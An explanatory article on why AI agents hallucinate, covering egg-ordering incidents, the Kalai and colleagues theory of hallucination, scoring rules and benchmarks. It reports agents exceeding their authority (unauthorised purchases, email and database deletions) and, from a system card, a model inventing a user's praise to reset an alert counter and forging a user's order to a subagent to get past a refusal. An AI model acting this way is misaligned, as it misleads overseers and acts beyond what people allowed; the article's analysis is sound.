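# Hallucination and unexplained decisions in AI agents, and what explainability methods offer

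## What does it mean for an AI agent to hallucinate, to decide and to explain itself?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and seeing the result. This includes programs that fill a shopping cart, sort an inbox or move a robot's arm, but not a program that answers one question and stops. Most agents now run on deep learning, which uses large neural networks that learn their behaviour from examples and practice, unlike older software, which followed rules that a programmer wrote. Agents sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they act on invented facts. When a person asks an agent why it did something, the answer may also be invented. Researchers in the field of explainability look for better answers, either from the agent itself or from measurements of it.

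A grocery order from November 2026 shows both problems on a small scale. Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, gave an AI agent a photo of his shopping list, and 72 eggs arrived at his house. Landymore (2026) described his subsequent exchange with the agent in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, published by the news site Futurism. The agent confirmed that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart. When Smith demanded an explanation, it said it had no good answer and could find no note about why it chose four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, the agent replied, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me."

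The story rests on one screenshot, which Smith posted on X. Landymore does not identify the agent's maker and reports no log of the run, so a reader cannot check what the agent received or did. According to the agent, Smith checked out the cart himself, so he would have had a chance to notice the eggs. The exchange is still useful because almost all the terms one would use to describe it (decided, hallucinated, explained, no reason) are ambiguous.

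### Three kinds of agent

The explanations an agent can give depend a good deal on how it is built. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has at its core a policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes a policy as $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, meaning the probability of taking action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the context $c_t$, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula for the total reward, $\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that shrinks distant rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$,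 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Such a policy often turns sensor readings into movements without handling any words, so it can't answer a person who asks why it acted.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 is a recent example. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid robot, controlled by the model, that is asked to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

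An LLM planner uses a large language model to turn a goal into a sequence of actions. A large language model is a network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Smith's grocery agent was presumably an LLM planner. Because these planners produce text, they can always produce something that looks like a reason.

Many robots combine the last two. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoids use one model to draw up the plan and a second, a vision-language-action model, to turn the plan into low-level commands. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, one such humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in order for assembly. The planner tracked the overall job while the newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind reported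 a 96% success rate, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figure is. Splitting the work this way also limits what the robot can explain. If it drops a bracket, the planner can report which step it requested, but the error occurred in the second model, which cannot describe it in words.

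### One turn of the loop

Yao and colleagues introduced the repeating cycle of thought, action and observation that many LLM planners still follow. They tested it partly in a simulated household, where the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. In one run, which they wrote by hand as an example for the model to imitate, the agent must put a clean lettuce on the dining table. It has opened the fridge and found a cup, an egg and some potatoes, then gone to the dining table, where the simulator lists a lettuce among the cutlery and mugs.

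In one turn of the cycle, the model first writes a thought, that it has found the lettuce and next needs to take it. The thought changes nothing in the kitchen, but it joins the context, the running text that the model reads before it writes anything more, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where $\hat{a}_t$ is the thought. The model then writes an action, a command to take the lettuce from the table, and the simulator carries it out. The simulator returns an observation, a sentence confirming that the agent has picked up the lettuce, and this also joins the context. In the next turn, the lettuce goes to the sink. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the cycle as repeating until the model issues a finishing command or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

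An LLM planner "decides" by generating the next piece of text. If that text is a command, the software around the model executes it.

Writing thoughts down does improve the decisions. In the household tests, Google's 2022 model PaLM solved 71% of the games with the best prompts that included thoughts and 45% with the best that didn't. Observations help in a different way, by giving the model information from outside itself. Yao and colleagues also gave PaLM questions that require several facts, and labelled 50 wrong answers from each method by hand. When the model only reasoned, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures. When it could look things up in Wikipedia between thoughts, they accounted for none, although faulty reasoning rose from 16% of the failures to 47%. PaLM is long obsolete and these percentages are a poor guide to current models, but observations still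 help in the same way.

On a real robot that support is weaker. The household simulator's information about the lettuce was always correct, but a robot has to work out from video what has just happened, and it can get this wrong. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report a test in which DeepMind's current planner had to judge how far along a task was, choosing among five bands from "0–20%" to "80–100%". It chose the right band 57.4% of the time. The planner also now watches continuous video and works out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. False information can therefore enter the loop as an observation, before the model has reasoned about anything.

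### Why engineers call these systems black boxes

Yao and colleagues thought their loop would make agents easier to understand, because a person could read the thoughts and see the basis for each action. But the network generates thoughts the same way it generates commands, so the thoughts need explaining too, and experiments are needed to test whether they reflect the real causes of the agent's actions. Yao and colleagues themselves call reasoning without contact with the outside world a "static black box".

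The phrase refers to how a network stores what it has learned. *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications* (Raptis, Kapoutsis and Kosmatopoulos, 2025) mentions PaLM-E, a model for controlling robots that has 562 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. To pick the next word, the network converts the context into long lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds them using the parameters. It repeats this through many layers until it has a score for every word it could write, and software picks one of the high-scoring words. A hand-written shopping program might contain a line that adds a carton whenever fewer than six eggs remain, and that line would be the reason for the purchase. In a network, the purchase results from billions of small multiplications, and none of the numbers involved stands for the reason "he is low on eggs".

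The black-box argument shows that the reason for a decision is not written down anywhere in the network for someone to look up. This has little to do with secrecy, since the owner of a 562-billion-parameter model could read every parameter without finding the reason. The decision still has a cause, because every step is arithmetic that can in principle be traced. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than the common one that deep-learning agents cannot justify their decisions, and it leaves open whether a researcher could reconstruct the reason. Few people in robotics seem to have asked. Raptis and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys of robots that use language models and found that the surveys rarely cover whether a user can question the robot's reasoning or get an intelligible answer.

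### Hallucinated actions and ordinary mistakes

In a language model, hallucination means content that is plausible but false, or that the model's input does not support. An agent can also take hallucinated actions, which *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from other wrong actions by their cause. It counts an action as wrong if it is incorrect or worse than it could have been, and as hallucinated if it is wrong because of fabricated or misperceived information about the task, the history or the surroundings. Clicking a button that does not exist is a hallucinated action, while navigating to the wrong page may be an ordinary error. Wrong actions can also come from not knowing how a piece of software works, or from bad planning, as when a robot tries to walk before it has stood up.

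In the simulated household's lettuce run, the agent checks the fridge first, because lettuces are often kept there, and finds none. This is a wrong guess rather than a hallucination, because the agent's preceding thought called the fridge only a likely place. In another run, an agent without written thoughts hallucinates a pepper shaker in a sink basin. It keeps issuing commands as though the shaker were there, even though the text it has been given shows that it is not.

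Lin and colleagues define hallucination more loosely, as fictitious or erroneous operations that stem from overconfidence at any stage of the agent's work. This definition usefully includes errors that start small and grow over many steps. But "erroneous" covers nearly every failure an agent can have, so the term no longer helps anyone find the fault. The narrower definition is better for finding faults, though it is harder to apply than it looks.

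Another egg purchase involved OpenAI's agent Operator. In 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and it bought some without his permission. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives the price as $31. The eggs were on the "list" this time, but the agent lacked authority to buy them. Zhang and colleagues would count that as hallucination if the agent acted on an intention that Fowler had never stated.

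A case from February 2026 is even harder to classify. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent appears to have lost her instruction when it compressed a very large inbox to fit its working memory. Zhang and colleagues list the loss of relevant history through limited context among the causes of wrong actions that are not hallucinations, but they also list violating a task's constraints as a type of hallucination. The deletion fits both descriptions, and choosing between them depends on whether the instruction was still in the agent's memory, which the deletions alone did not show.

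Smith's egg order is the clearest of the three cases. He called it a hallucination, and he was right if the agent put eggs on a list that had none. But if the agent was repeating an earlier grocery order, it made an ordinary mistake about what he wanted that week.

### Explaining, justifying, and sounding right

The agent's last answer to Smith, that it added the eggs "without any reason", confuses explanation with justification. An explanation is an account of what caused a decision, while a justification gives reasons that show the decision was warranted, whatever caused it. No one could find a justification for the 72 eggs, but the decision to add them certainly had a cause somewhere in the photo, the context and the arithmetic, which the agent's answer doesn't identify.

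An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the decision, and plausible if a listener would find it believable. Neither quality guarantees the other. Suppose a household robot throws out fresh milk, and an engineer finds that it discards anything in a blue carton because most of the spoiled food in its training came in blue packaging. When she puts the same milk in a white carton, the robot keeps it. "It threw the milk away because the carton was blue" is then a faithful explanation, though it doesn't justify the decision. It still helps her predict what the robot will do with the next blue carton and correct the robot's behavior.

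The misread shopping list is the opposite case. The explanation sounded plausible because people often misread lists, but it was false because the list had no line for eggs. (The agent may have mistaken another line for eggs, which would be a different explanation, but nobody seems to have checked.) Yue's agent may also have given a plausible but false explanation. When she asked whether it remembered her rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it, you're right to be upset." If the rule had dropped out of its working memory before the deletions began, the agent was wrong about the cause, even though its confession sounded candid.

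Confessions generally deserve some suspicion. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* recounts how a coding agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a car rental software company, in nine seconds. When the founder asked why, the agent said it had ignored its own guardrails. It admitted that the deletion was unjustified but did not indicate what made it ignore them.

Zhang and colleagues also use "unfaithful", but for actions that depart from what the agent was told or has seen. An agent can take an unfaithful action without giving an unfaithful explanation. For example, it might invent a button, click it, and then accurately describe what it did.

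### Agents in shared spaces

All this matters more when an agent works among people, because the person harmed by a mistake may not have given the instruction and usually cannot see the context behind it. The AI manager of a Stockholm café set up by the company Andon Labs ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the staff objected, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Yue could not stop her agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. A robot may leave people even less time to intervene. Raptis and colleagues cite an earlier survey's warning that a kitchen robot acting on a misconception could start a fire. A nurse who sees a robot wheeling a tray towards the wrong bed has a few seconds to decide whether it is acting on information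 she does not have. Hansen and Xu report that their planner halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear, which protects the nurse from a collision but does not stop the tray from going to the wrong patient.

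## Why do language models make things up?

A robot may take a tray to the wrong patient because it misread a door sign or because its planner invented the room number. Language models readily invent such details. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of their group, Adam Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

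The group explained such answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which drew wide attention and some published opposition. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. A model first learns to predict the next word, in pretraining, and then its developers adjust it to give helpful and accurate answers, in post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the tests developers rely on afterwards reward guessing.

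### Recognising a true statement and writing one

The argument starts from a task that looks easier than writing. Someone shows the model a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half plausible errors chosen at random, and the model has to sort them. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can attempt it without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement it could write. It accepts a statement if that probability is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. (The threshold is $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors.)

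They then prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. $|V|$ is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and $|E|$ is the number that are invalid. The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all the statements it accepts and their total probability in the kind of text it learned from.

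The 2 comes from how much each mistake counts in the model's writing compared with its sorting. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with probability above $1/|E|$. All the errors together make up half of the pile, so this one makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of it. The mistake therefore counts at least twice as much in the writing as in the sorting. True statements that the model wrongly rejects have a similar effect. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as the training text does, and since few of them are true, most of that probability goes to errors.

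Birthdays are an extreme case of the bound. For a person whose birthday never appears in the training text, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, plus the option of saying "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about half a percent. The model can tell the right date from the wrong ones no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half. The bound then implies that $\text{err}$ is close to 1. A model that imitates text containing people's birthdays will state birthdays too, and for these people nearly all of them will be false.

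A model can make few errors despite the bound if $\delta$ is large. One that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because its output would look nothing like the text it learned from. Pretraining tends to push $\delta$ towards zero, because if the accepted statements had too much or too little probability in total, scaling their probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. Post-training can increase $\delta$ again, and Kalai and colleagues say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

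Missing facts are only one reason language models fail to tell true statements from false ones. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has one D and was spelled out in the question. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, usually several letters long, which makes counting letters hard.

### Facts that appear only once

We can estimate how many facts a model will have missed using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species. The method uses the number of species seen exactly once to estimate how many have not been seen yet. Suppose a birdwatcher records 200 birds, and 10 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 10 in 200, or 5%.

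The same reasoning applies to facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A calibrated model will state unfamiliar birthdays about that often, and it can only guess them. Kalai and colleagues call the share of one-off facts the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, and prove that with at least 99% probability

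$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. With a billion examples, perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the floor is about 19%. With a million examples it drops to about 8%, so the rule of thumb that one-off facts set the error rate needs a lot of data behind it. For the capitals of countries, which appear over and over, the singleton rate is near zero and the theorem sets no floor. Models rarely get capitals wrong.

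The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that the model never saw the answers to certain questions. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were chosen after training, so no sorting rule can do better than chance on them.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films, and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because the models also became less well calibrated. Deliberately making models overconfident, by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, cut hallucination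 by up to 40%. In language models fine-tuned on biographies, the reduction was significant in six of eight set-ups. These results are good support for the mechanism, but they come from small, artificial collections of facts. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, matching the initials and employers of two of the theory's authors, Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

Fake references fit the theory less well. Authors publicise their work, so most publications appear many times in the training text and should have a low singleton rate, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. That is plausible, but it means that the singleton floor, which accounts for invented birthdays, doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

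### Tests that reward guessing

Developers can still train a model to say "I don't know" afterwards. Kalai and colleagues say hallucination persists because of how developers and leaderboards score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is 60% sure of an answer scores 0.6 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Guessing gives a higher expected score even when the model is only 1% sure, as it does for a student taking a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

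Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points. The same guess scores $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ on average, so abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses $L$ points and the model's chance of being right is $p$, guessing is better than abstaining only when $p - (1-p)L > 0$, or $p > L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini first. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and hardly ever abstained, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would score about −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini about −5.

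Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench grades replies to real users' questions from 1 to 10, and under its instructions a fair answer containing hallucinations can score higher (5 or 6) than an unhelpful "I don't know" (3 or 4). SWE-bench, an influential programming test, gives zero to both a broken patch and an admission that the model could not find the fault.

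### Telling the model how it will score

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might state that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. Another might state that only right answers count, so the model should make its best guess. The same model can then guess on exams and still be careful when used for real work.

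They tried this in February 2026 on four models that were close to the best at the time. They also tested each model with a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, errors cost 1 |
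|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard greatly reduces false answers. Based on the scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. Yet the safeguard makes every model look worse under ordinary scoring, and better only under open rubrics. The experiment is meant to show that a developer who watches only accuracy would throw out a safeguard that works.

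However, the middle column slightly overstates the safeguard's benefit. When there was no penalty, the instructions forbade abstaining, so the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers, which would be expected to produce small gains. A hidden penalty of 1 point also favoured the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, so much of the benefit comes from the old idea of penalising errors.

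Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer did not make them careful enough, either. They abstained more as the penalty grew, but with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had abstained on every question. People also seldom tell an assistant how sure it should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Do the incentives cause the guessing?

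The scoring argument describes the mathematically best strategy for taking a test. It does not show that models learn this strategy in training, and neither version of the paper reports an experiment comparing models trained under two different scoring rules.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after post-training on 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking explicitly for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not in the pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. One would expect this if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. The results also suggest that post-training can add many errors to those left over from pretraining.

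But Naboulsi had also preregistered a prediction that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent a citation is strongest, and that prediction failed. He also points out that models may simply be following instructions when they supply sources to someone who asks for them. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The models he tested had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. For now, the claim that scoring rules cause hallucination to persist is reasonable and has some supporting evidence, but the proof covers only the pretraining half of the theory.

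### Is hallucination inevitable?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues that it is, and offers a proof based on diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. If all the models and all the questions are numbered, one can write an answer key in which the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one answer wrong, whatever its design or training. Further theorems extend the result to infinitely many questions and to every model that a computer can run.

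The proof is sound, but its answer key is designed only to make the models fail, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about things people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in its title. The proof also counts "I don't know" as a failure because it doesn't match the answer key, whereas OpenAI counts it as a success. This difference explains much of the disagreement. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts both arguments, that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination and that scoring rules add to it.

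Abstaining to avoid errors also means losing some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. In the SimpleQA experiment, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's correct answers by about one in seven.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns which words go together but has no record of what is true. Where the training text has little on a topic, the model fills the gap with words that fit. Better incentives might teach it to write "I don't know" more often, but it would still have no basis for deciding when to do so.

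The SimpleQA results count against this last step. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Under an open rubric with instructions to guess every time, it answered almost everything, but its correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of those it had previously declined. It had been declining questions it was likely to get wrong, which requires some internal signal of which questions it can answer. Researchers have found features inside networks that indicate whether a model recognizes a name.

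Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger case about guarantees. Their remedy, the Licensing Oracle, checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. In their tests it stopped every false answer. Checking against a complete and correct database avoids the errors that a signal inside the model will sometimes make. But few of the things an agent has to know, such as what is on someone's grocery list, are in such a database.

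### Looking things up and asking again

The most common remedy is retrieval. Before answering, the system searches a collection of documents and places the relevant passages in the model's context. The model can then copy a birthday from those passages, even if it appeared only once in training or never. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the proof that hallucination is inevitable as a reason to rely on such outside help, including human checks. The system can still retrieve the wrong document, or the model can misreport the right one. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which search a database of case law before they answer. Those tools are now old, but retrieval also can't help with a question that has no recorded answer.

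Semantic entropy is a way to detect guessing without looking anything up. The system asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how much they vary. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Five answers that all mean 30 September, however worded, form one group and give an entropy of 0. If four agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.5, and if all five dates differ, it is about 1.6. When the entropy is too high, the system abstains or asks a person. This method would have flagged DeepSeek's three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

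Grouping by meaning matters because a model can phrase one fact in many ways, and counting different wordings as disagreement would raise false alarms. The two-answer safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment is a cruder version of this method. Both can miss a false answer that the model gives every time, for example because it has learned a common misconception, since the answers agree and the entropy is low. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation needed, which matters for an agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a run.

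Developers can also work directly on getting models to abstain. *I-CALM* (2026) describes research that trains models to do this by adding an explicit option to decline or changing the rewards. Its own approach leaves the model unchanged, which takes fewer resources.

### Where the newest models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the most current picture. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer raises the score, a wrong answer lowers it by the same amount, and a refusal leaves it unchanged, so a model should expect to gain from guessing only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

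When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67. The improvement is probably larger than the difference between the two scores, because the new version drops questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old one.

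Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which readers often take for the share of all answers that are wrong. It is actually the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong. It declines or only partly answers the other 9% or so. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12 out of 21), even though it gets only about one question in eight wrong. When the model does not know something, it still answers wrongly more often than not.

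An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so it gave false answers to about 37% of all questions, or roughly 0.65 false answers for every correct one. The website Live in the Future made the usual mistake of dividing the hallucination rate by the accuracy, and reported about 1.5 confident false answers for every correct one.

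A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model can reach one by declining to answer almost every question it would get wrong, even if that is nearly every question. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, and the next lowest, at 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters. Someone choosing a model for an agent needs to know its accuracy too, since an agent that constantly declines to answer won't finish its task.

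## How do invented facts become wrong actions?

A person can check a birthday that a chatbot invents before relying on it, but an agent often acts on its invention immediately, and the result becomes part of what it reads at the next step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a small example from the company's monitoring of internal use. Someone had asked the model to count consecutive alerts that drew no human response. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and reset the counter. Anyone who looked at the counter afterwards would have thought a person was answering the alerts.

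### How one error leads to the next

Lin and colleagues describe an agent as working from a belief state, $b_t$, which is its picture of its surroundings at step $t$. Given a goal $g$, it forms a plan and then turns the plan into an action:

$$p_t = \Phi(b_t, g), \qquad a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$$

The true state of the surroundings, $s_t$, appears in neither formula because the agent can't see it directly. But what happens next depends on $s_t$ and the action, whatever the agent believes. In one of the paper's examples, a command to turn off the lights fails 10% of the time because of network delays or system errors. An agent that records the lights as off simply because it sent the command will be wrong in those cases, and it will plan its next step as if the lights were off.

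A new observation can correct a false belief, but the belief can also survive evidence against it, because the agent computes its next belief state from its previous beliefs, memory and last action as well as from the observation. In an LLM planner, most of the belief state is the text in the context, which includes both genuine observations and the model's own false statements.

Small error rates matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of introducing a false belief, and any false belief ruins the task. A 10-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10}$), but a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). If the agent catches nine out of ten false beliefs before they do harm, the 100-step task also succeeds about 90% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and many are harmless, so these numbers are only illustrative, but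 they show why an agent on a long task needs to catch its errors as well as avoid them.

False information can also spread from one agent to another. In another case from Anthropic's monitoring, a user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review. A second agent, working under Fable 5.1, refused to post it without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and gave it an order in the user's name, saying that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had written neither the review nor the order. This was closer to a lie than a hallucination, since the model had discussed in its reasoning how to make the order pass as the user's. A safeguard blocked the command, but nothing in the new agent's context would have shown that the order was false.

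### Mark's password goes to Mike

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of one error leading to another in a simulated software company, where agents use real office software and chat with simulated colleagues. The agent had to message several people about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it needed to click a button and then type Mark Johnson's name to open a chat with him. It tried to do both in a single command, which the software didn't accept, so the screen still showed the chat with Mike. The agent assumed it had switched chats and sent Mark's password to Mike.

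The agent got the command wrong because it didn't know how the software worked, an ordinary mistake that would have done no harm on its own. It hallucinated one step later, when it acted as though it was in Mark's chat even though the screen showed otherwise. An engineer who saw only the leaked password would have to work back through the record to find this out.

Zhang and colleagues classify hallucinated actions by what they contradict. An action can be unfaithful to the agent's observations, as the password message was. It is unfaithful to the history if it conflicts with what the agent has already done or learned, for example by repeating a completed step. It is unfaithful to the instructions if it breaks the limits of the task, uses tools that don't exist or relies on wishes the user never expressed.

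Agents also sometimes give colleagues invented answers. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to ask a simulated chief technology officer, Sarah Johnson, whether it could take down some code repositories for a security audit. She asked how long they would be offline. The agent's context didn't include this information, but it replied that the inspection should take "about 1-2 weeks". A real manager would have based her decision on a made-up schedule.

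The categories are useful because they suggest different fixes. Rereading the screen before sending a message might have prevented the mistake with Mark's password, but it would not have helped with Sarah's question, because the answer wasn't on the screen. The agent needed to tell her that it didn't know, or ask the person who had given it the task.

### Freezing an agent before a risky decision

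Hallucinations like these are hard to study because an agent rarely acts the same way in two runs. A slightly different click early on can lead to a different page, and the agent then never reaches the situation being studied. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents in six existing test environments and picked out moments where hallucination was likely. At each one, they saved the agent's full input (its instructions, history and latest observation). They then gave this snapshot to other models and asked for only the next action.

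They kept only snapshots that contained enough information for the right decision, so a model couldn't fail just because it lacked a fact. They also had OpenAI's o4-mini create variations, for example by changing a simulated colleague's question. The same model judged each response, giving 2 points if it was faithful, 1 if it was incomplete (for example, if it kept searching for a missing field) and 0 if it was a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of snapshots that scored 0.

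Overall hallucination rates ranged from 26% to 44%, and 11 of the 13 models listed were above 30%. Rates were highest when the goal was impossible, with GPT-4o hallucinating on 59% of those snapshots and Llama-3.3-70B on 65%. When the screen failed to change as expected, as in the password case, the rates were 38% for GPT-4o and 21% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pop-up advertisements misled most models 2% of the time or less.

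These rates don't measure how often agents hallucinate in normal work, because the researchers chose risky moments to test. A snapshot also can't show whether an agent would have recovered on its next step.

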